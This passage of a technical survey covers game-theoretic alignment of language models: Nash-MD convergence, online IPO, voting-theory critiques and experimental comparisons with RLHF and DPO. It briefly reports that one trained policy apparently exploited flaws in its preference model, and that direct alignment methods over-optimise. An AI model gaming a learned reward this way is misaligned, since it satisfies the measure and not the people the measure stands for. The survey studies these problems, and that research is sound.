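Suppose there are two answers, 80% of people prefer the first, the reference policy is 50/50, and the current policy is 80/20. With τ = 0.1 and η = 5, mixing the current policy with the reference takes the square root of the current odds, which turns 4:1 into 2:1. The first answer's win rate is 0.3 higher than the second's against any opponent, so the improvement step multiplies those odds by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, and the new policy is 90/10. Another step at the same learning rate gives 93/7, and the equilibrium is 95/5.

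The convergence proof follows the KL divergence from the equilibrium $\pi^*_\tau$ to the current policy. Mixing in the reference multiplies this divergence by 1 − ητ but leaves a term that compares how far the equilibrium and the mixture are from the reference. The improvement step adds η(½ − P($\pi^*_\tau$ ≻ $\tilde\pi_t$)) and an error of at most 2η². Apart from that error, the extra terms sum to η(½ − $P_\tau$($\pi^*_\tau$ ≻ $\tilde\pi_t$)). This cannot be positive, because the equilibrium gets at least one half against any opponent in the penalised game. Hence

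$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1})\le(1-\eta\tau)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t)+2\eta^2,$$

and with a learning rate of 2/(τ(t+2)) at step t,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T)\le\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The bound applies to the last policy that training produces, whereas many older methods guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. When preferences form a cycle, a policy that favours y₁ may move to y₃, then to y₂ and back to y₁, without settling. To use the average, developers would have to store many copies of a large model. Nash-MD needs only the current and reference policies, which RLHF with a KL penalty needs anyway.

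### How far the convergence theory reaches

At τ = 0.008, the value in the group's summarisation experiments, the bound is still about 12.5 after 10,000 steps. With a divergence that large, the equilibrium's typical answers could be hundreds of thousands of times less likely under the trained policy. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would take 1.25 million steps. The game already limits the reference policy's divergence from the equilibrium to 1/(2τ), or 62.5, and the theorem's bound is weaker than that for the first 2,000 steps or so. Actual training may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

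The theorem also covers only tabular policies, in which every answer has its own adjustable probability, and it assumes exact win rates. The version for language models estimates gradients from sampled answers and mixes the two policies one token at a time. This does not produce the same distribution as mixing whole answers, and Munos and colleagues leave that difference to future work.

Later algorithms have better guarantees. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, analyse an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, then updates the original policy using the gradient measured there. With exact gradients, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step, much faster than Nash-MD's 1/T bound. Convergence still slows when τ is small, because the factor approaches 1 as the penalty weakens. With gradients from samples, the method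 reaches only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which grows as the penalty weakens. Horwitz and colleagues also name MPO and EGPO, two 2025 algorithms that aim for the same equilibrium.

### Where IPO and Nash learning meet

Offline IPO compares answers from a fixed policy μ. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, asked what happens if both answers come from the policy in training and a preference model judges them. Piot is one of the paper's authors. The loss stays the same, but π replaces μ in the formula for IPO's optimum, so training can only come to rest where

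$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(P(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big).$$

The right-hand side is the best reply to π in the regularised game, so a policy that satisfies the equation is the best reply to itself and therefore the regularised Nash equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average gradient of online IPO equals that of self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself. Self-play is Nash-MD without the reference policy in the opponent's mixture.

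In the example with three types, offline IPO at τ = 0.01 gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 59%, 13% and 28% if μ and πref are uniform. Online IPO's fixed point is about 35%, 35% and 30%. As y₁ becomes more common, y₂ is compared with it more often, so y₂'s win rate rises and y₁'s probability falls again. This doesn't happen in offline IPO because the opponent, μ, never changes. With only two answers, the gap between their win rates is the same against every opponent, so both versions have the same optimum.

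The equivalence does not hold for DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is also a stationary point of online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues show that, with two answers, online DPO shares the equilibrium only if people are split 50/50 between them. The equivalence also does not prove that online IPO reaches the equilibrium when a large network learns from noisy samples.

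### Is this the right way to combine preferences?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) identify the unpenalised Nash equilibrium with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn studied in 1984. They identify unpenalised RLHF with the Borda count, which picks the option with the highest average win rate.

The two rules can disagree when there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium always selects this answer and that RLHF may not. In their example, two people rank the answers y₁, y₂, y₃ and three people rank them y₃, y₁, y₂. A majority prefers y₃ to each alternative, so the equilibrium is y₃, but RLHF picks y₁. Liu and colleagues count this against RLHF, though one could defend its choice because nobody ranks y₁ below second, while two of the five people rank y₃ last.

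If there is no Condorcet winner, a natural fallback is the Smith set, the smallest group of answers in which every member beats every answer outside it. With no ties, the equilibrium uses only answers from this set. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that this holds not only when the payoffs are raw preference probabilities but also for many other payoffs, including the log-odds behind RLHF. To find a Condorcet winner, a preference model only has to get the majority's choice right on each pair. To stay within the Smith set, its predictions for the two orderings of each pair must also add up to 1. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use, including the one in the Nash learning paper, do not guarantee this.

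The equilibrium still need not produce answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. If 51% of people prefer y₁ to y₂ and there are no other answers, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives y₁. Whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds with no ties, it always gives the highest-scoring answer, because that answer is a Condorcet winner. Some researchers would rather have preference matching, in which y₁ would appear 51% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can, in general, make preference matching the unique equilibrium.

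Their theorem covers games without a KL penalty. With log-odds payoffs, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the penalised equilibrium does match Bradley-Terry preferences, because the fixed-point formula gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. However, no language model starts from a uniform distribution over texts.

### How satisfied are people on average?

A majority may have only a slight preference while the minority cares a great deal. Gölz and colleagues therefore measure distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average satisfaction and what a method delivers. They assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and compares answers by a personal Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. With unlimited data, the distortion of Nash learning is at most

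$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5, so at β = 5 the equilibrium delivers at least 39% of the best possible average. The proof relies on the equilibrium winning at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including the one that satisfies people most. Since satisfaction and win rates are linked, this limits how far the equilibrium can fall behind that policy. The result also holds with a KL penalty if the equilibrium is compared only with policies no further from the reference than it is.

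No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer very highly, while the majority slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, every pair splits 50/50, so no method can tell from the data which answer the minority values so highly.

RLHF and DPO do worse in this analysis. Their distortion is at least about β for large β even without a penalty, and it can grow exponentially in β when the policy must stay close to the reference. In the bad case, nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that the reference policy almost never gives. The scores of the other two answers then reflect how they do against c, although the policy must choose between those two. This shows that dependence on sampling can greatly increase distortion, but the example relies on a large mismatch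 between the sampling and reference policies. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when these policies are the same.

The guarantee for Nash learning covers only the population as a whole. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend it to many overlapping groups at once by letting the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

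### Should a model randomise its answers?

One objection is that randomising makes less sense in a conversation than in a contest. It stops an opponent in rock-paper-scissors from predicting a player's next move, but someone asking a question is not trying to exploit the model. In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium gives each person their least favourite answer a third of the time.

If there are no ties, the unpenalised equilibrium randomises only when no answer beats all the others. Any fixed answer would then lose to some alternative by a majority. In the three-person example, always giving y₁ would be no better on average, since person 3 would always get their favourite and person 2 their least favourite. The mixture spreads the good and bad results among the three people. However, the equilibrium does not necessarily represent everyone, because Liu and colleagues show that it can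 leave out an answer in the Smith set.

How much this matters depends on how often real prompts lack a Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of having one falls towards zero as the number of answers grows, but their proof relies on the same assumptions about random rankings as their result on cycles. When a model can tell users apart, tailoring answers to them is better than randomising. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups that each value a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both groups the same achieves an average of one half, while a policy that gives each group its preferred answer achieves 1.

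Horwitz and colleagues object to averages because two policies can have the same win rate even if one occasionally produces a disastrous answer. They replace the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and show that self-play still finds a unique equilibrium if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to the aversion to risk. Because small samples give biased estimates of risk, they also propose a Stackelberg game, in which one player leads and the other responds, here by tracking and correcting the bias.

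The paper's main analysis applies the risk measure to the opponent's answers, so it penalises an answer whose results vary from one opposing answer to another. Separate versions of the measure address risks to a particular group of users or from a dangerous kind of prompt.

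## What experiments on language models found

The DeepMind group first tested its methods on one task, text summarisation, with models that were small even for the time. Other groups later tried IPO and Nash learning on larger chat models.

### Nash learning against RLHF

Munos and colleagues trained Google's T5X language models to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They fitted a reward model and a preference model, each with 3 billion parameters, to the same 92,820 human comparisons. On test pairs, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time at its best and the reward model 76%. Giving each answer a single score therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on this task.

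The exact Nash-MD step is impractical for a language model, so the group used a policy-gradient version. The policy writes an answer y, an opponent writes y′, and training changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\left(P(y\succ y'|x)-\tfrac12-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right).$$

The training update makes a response y more likely if its advantage over an opponent's response y′ outweighs the penalty for leaving the reference policy. As in the exact version of the algorithm, the opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies. "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" tested weights on the reference policy from 0, which is self-play, to 1, where the opponent is the fixed starting model.

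After the policies had trained for 10,000 steps, PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, compared their summaries in place of human raters. It judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, giving a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

| Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
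| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed starting model) | 14.8% |

A small weight worked best, but the fall from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise to 56.1% are hard to explain by the choice of summaries alone. They may reflect differences between training runs, which the margin of error does not cover.

The policy trained only to beat the starting model did worst. It beat that model 94% of the time, less often than any other trained policy did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited flaws in the preference model.

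Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF is not like for like, because the two approaches learned from different models of human preference and the group did not try to find the best settings for each. When judged by the preference model used in training, with the KL penalty included, the self-play policy beat RLHF 74% of the time, but when judged by PaLM 2, the two were about level.

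The Nash-MD policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others, so it was not part of any cycle. Among the others, RLHF beat self-play, self-play beat one of the policies trained against an average of past policies, and that policy beat RLHF. All three margins were within the error, so this is not good evidence of a cycle. The experiment therefore did not show the problem that Nash learning is meant to solve, although preferences could still form cycles on individual prompts.

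### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues then tested online IPO, which has the same average update as self-play, and a new method, IPO-MD. IPO-MD keeps the IPO loss but draws both answers from Nash-MD's mixture of the current and reference policies. For the same mixture weight β, IPO-MD and the policy-gradient version of Nash-MD have the same fixed point. Mixing the policy at that point with the reference policy once more gives the Nash equilibrium for a penalty of τ/(1 − β), which is 14% stronger than τ at β = 0.125. Nash-MD adjusts the probability of only one answer in each pair, while IPO-MD adjusts both, which can make its updates less noisy.

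The policy had 770 million parameters and trained on news articles from the XSum dataset, though its preference model learned from the TL;DR comparisons. For each new method, the group chose the settings that did best against a fixed RLHF policy, then repeated the training with three random seeds. PaLM 2 again acted as judge.

| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO |
|---|---|
| IPO-MD | 51.5% |
| Online DPO | 60.8% |
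| Online SLiC | 60.8% |
| Nash-MD | 62.1% |
| RLHF | 79.1% |

The comparison with RLHF favors the other methods, because the group selected them for their ability to beat that particular RLHF policy. The comparison with DPO is fairer. The best τ was 1 for IPO and 5 for DPO, a ratio close to the factor of four that the theory predicts, although the group tried no values in between. The experiment does not test whether DPO overfits unanimous data. The preference model supplied a probability for each pair instead of a single verdict, so DPO's ideal score gaps were finite.

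The two papers have conflicting results on whether mixing in the reference policy helps. In the first experiment, Nash-MD beat self-play 59% of the time. In the second, online IPO beat Nash-MD and performed about as well as IPO-MD. Munos and colleagues suggest that tuning could explain some of the differences, since they used the same settings for all their Nash methods. Nash-MD may also have had less tuning in the second experiment, because its listed τ of 0.008 comes from the earlier paper and is outside the search range Calandriello and colleagues report.

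Calandriello and colleagues take the strong results of online IPO and IPO-MD as a sign that the policies these methods train are closer to a Nash equilibrium. Neither paper reports a more direct test, which would be to train a new policy to beat each finished one.

### Online and offline training

Calandriello and colleagues also found that IPO and DPO did much better online than offline. They caution that their set-up strongly favoured online training because the starting model could already write good summaries.

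Guo, Zhang and colleagues, including Piot, had tested the same idea in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024). In their method, OAIF, the policy generates two answers at each step and a larger language model picks the better one. Human raters preferred the online versions of DPO, IPO and SLiC to the offline ones about 66% of the time on average. On TL;DR, raters choosing among answers from online DPO, the starting model, RLHF and RLHF with AI feedback preferred online DPO 58% of the time.

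*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by several of Piot's co-authors, investigated why online training outperforms offline training, which uses a fixed dataset. The experiments tested whether the dataset covers too few kinds of answers or contains worse ones, and neither explanation alone could convincingly account for the gap. The gap persisted with larger policies and also appeared with losses that do not contrast two answers. Offline training produced policies that were better at telling which of two answers people preferred but worse at writing good answers. This helps explain why a model with a low IPO or DPO loss on a fixed dataset can still write poor answers.

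### IPO in other groups' experiments

In January 2024, Rasul, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software, compared DPO, IPO and KTO on two 7-billion-parameter chat models. KTO learns from answers labelled good or bad. IPO did poorly at first, but after consulting its inventors, the team found that its own code mistakenly summed the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of averaging them. After the team fixed this, IPO matched DPO and beat KTO.

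Whether the code sums or averages over tokens matters because IPO aims for a gap of fixed size, which is much easier to reach by adding up small changes over 500 tokens than over five. The IPO paper's formula uses the probability of the whole answer, which corresponds to summing, so the corrected code, which averages, is strictly speaking a different loss. Not all later comparisons use the average; *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, writes the IPO loss without it.

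Several comparisons use AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. By this measure, IPO did worse than DPO in all four set-ups that Meng, Xia and Chen tested for their 2024 paper on SimPO, a method that needs no reference policy. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports the same order, but its figures for DPO and IPO appear to come from the SimPO paper, so the two papers probably count as one piece of evidence. *RePO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found DPO ahead in three of four set-ups, but it followed SimPO's experimental design, so its results are not fully independent either.

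| Model | Comparison | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | Deng and colleagues | 18.2% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Deng and colleagues | 40.3% | 35.6% |
| Mistral 7B Base | Deng and colleagues | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Deng and colleagues | 26.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Wu and colleagues | 40.2% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, newer preference data | Wu and colleagues | 48.2% | 40.6% |
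| Mistral 7B Instruct | Wu and colleagues | 20.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Wu and colleagues | 70.4% | 62.6% |

DPO's result on Mistral 7B Instruct differs by 6.5 points between the two papers, more than the gap between DPO and IPO in five of the eight rows. Both teams say they tuned the older methods thoroughly, but each was also promoting its own new method.

Results on other tasks were more even. Xiao and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the starting model's and with the preferred answers in the dataset. The average win rates on TL;DR were 64.4% for DPO and 64.3% for IPO. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, they were 64.3% for DPO and 59.2% for IPO. Xiao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and DPO did slightly better than IPO on five of seven reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. But on GSM8K,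 a set of school mathematics problems, the model's score fell from 28% to 22% with DPO and only to 27% with IPO.

### Did IPO resist overfitting?

The GSM8K result is consistent with IPO keeping the model closer to its starting point, but it is only one benchmark, and Xiao and colleagues do not report how far each policy moved. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained summarisation models with DPO, IPO and SLiC and tracked quality as the policies moved away from the reference. All three methods could over-optimise, with win rates that rose and then fell, often before the first pass through the data ended. This agrees with the GPO experiments. IPO's fixed target therefore did not remove the problem, and its stronger penalty did not generally give better answers.

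Deng and colleagues have newer data on overfitting, but they did not test IPO. In their test, DPO ranked unfamiliar answers less accurately than SimPO and their own method did.

The evidence is better for the general idea of limiting the gap between the two answers. Wu and colleagues stop training on a pair once the gap is large enough. Adding this cut-off to DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 48.2% to 50.3% on Llama 3 and from 70.4% to 73.8% on Gemma 2. IPO goes further and pushes large gaps back down. This may partly explain its lower scores, but no experiment here isolates the effect.

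Xiao and colleagues also point out a problem that IPO shares with DPO. Both losses depend only on the gap, so a model can satisfy them by making the preferred answer less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. This happened with DPO in their experiments. Adding a separate target for each answer improved both DPO and IPO on the dialogue data.

### Nash learning on larger models

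Two methods from 2024 brought the Nash approach to larger chat models. *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPPO), by Yue Wu and colleagues, works in rounds. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each answer would beat the others. Training then uses a squared error to fit the change in each answer's log-probability to

$$\eta\left(P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right).$$

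SPPO makes an answer more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons. With a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, it brought Llama 3 8B Instruct to a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% on AlpacaEval 2. It also did better than repeated rounds of DPO and IPO in the paper's tests.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO), by Rosset, Cheng and colleagues at Microsoft, also works in rounds, but it trains on pairs in which one answer is clearly better and uses a loss much like DPO's. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. GPT-4 judged the training pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the answers, so part of the gain may have come from learning from a stronger model.

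Later in 2024, Zhang, Yu and colleagues reached about 42% with *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, starting from a Llama 3 8B model and beating their own repeated DPO baseline. These results show that Nash methods can work well on chat models, but not that aiming for an equilibrium explains why. All three methods learn from fresh answers, which also helps DPO. When Calandriello and colleagues trained DPO and Nash-MD online, DPO won only 52% of the time, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

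### What developers use in 2026

There is little public evidence that developers of widely used models train with IPO or Nash-MD. Hugging Face has offered both in its open-source training library, TRL. The closest documented use is at Cohere, which Azar and Geist joined after their work on Nash learning. Cohere's 2025 report on its Command A model describes training with Contrastive Policy Gradient, which includes IPO as a special case.

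A different team at Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues, argued for keeping the reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a wide range of prompts. Their online method updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts. The best version also selects comparisons where 100 estimates of the reward differ most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The team extrapolates that at a million comparisons, the method would need a thousandth as many as offline RLHF.

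Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model. It did somewhat better than offline RLHF but clearly worse than online training with a reward model. They don't say which loss they used, so this doesn't directly test IPO. The test also favoured methods that score answers, because the human raters were simulated by a larger reward model that chose between answers using the Bradley-Terry formula, which rules out cyclic preferences.

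The method still resembles Nash learning in that it compares the policy's own answers with each other, and the main term in the policy's update is the preference probability minus one half, as in self-play. However, it computes this probability from two scores instead of using a preference model.

Asghari and colleagues describe their update as a variant of one from *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (2025), which Piot co-wrote. Its method can learn from good examples, bad examples or both, and does not need them in pairs. Piot's other work since 2024 also combines several kinds of feedback. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) introduced Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which learns from a rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs up or down. In tests on T5 models, DRO outperformed KTO.

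*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (2024) extended the Nash approach to whole conversations, with a judge that compares finished dialogues. In simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, this method did better than RLHF methods that treat each reply separately.

Piot has also continued to work on reward models. He co-wrote *RRM*, a 2025 paper on making them more robust by training them to ignore features unrelated to the prompt, such as an answer's length. RRM's model compares two answers at a time, as a preference model does. A policy trained with DPO on pairs chosen with this model had a length-controlled win rate of 52% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33% for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model.
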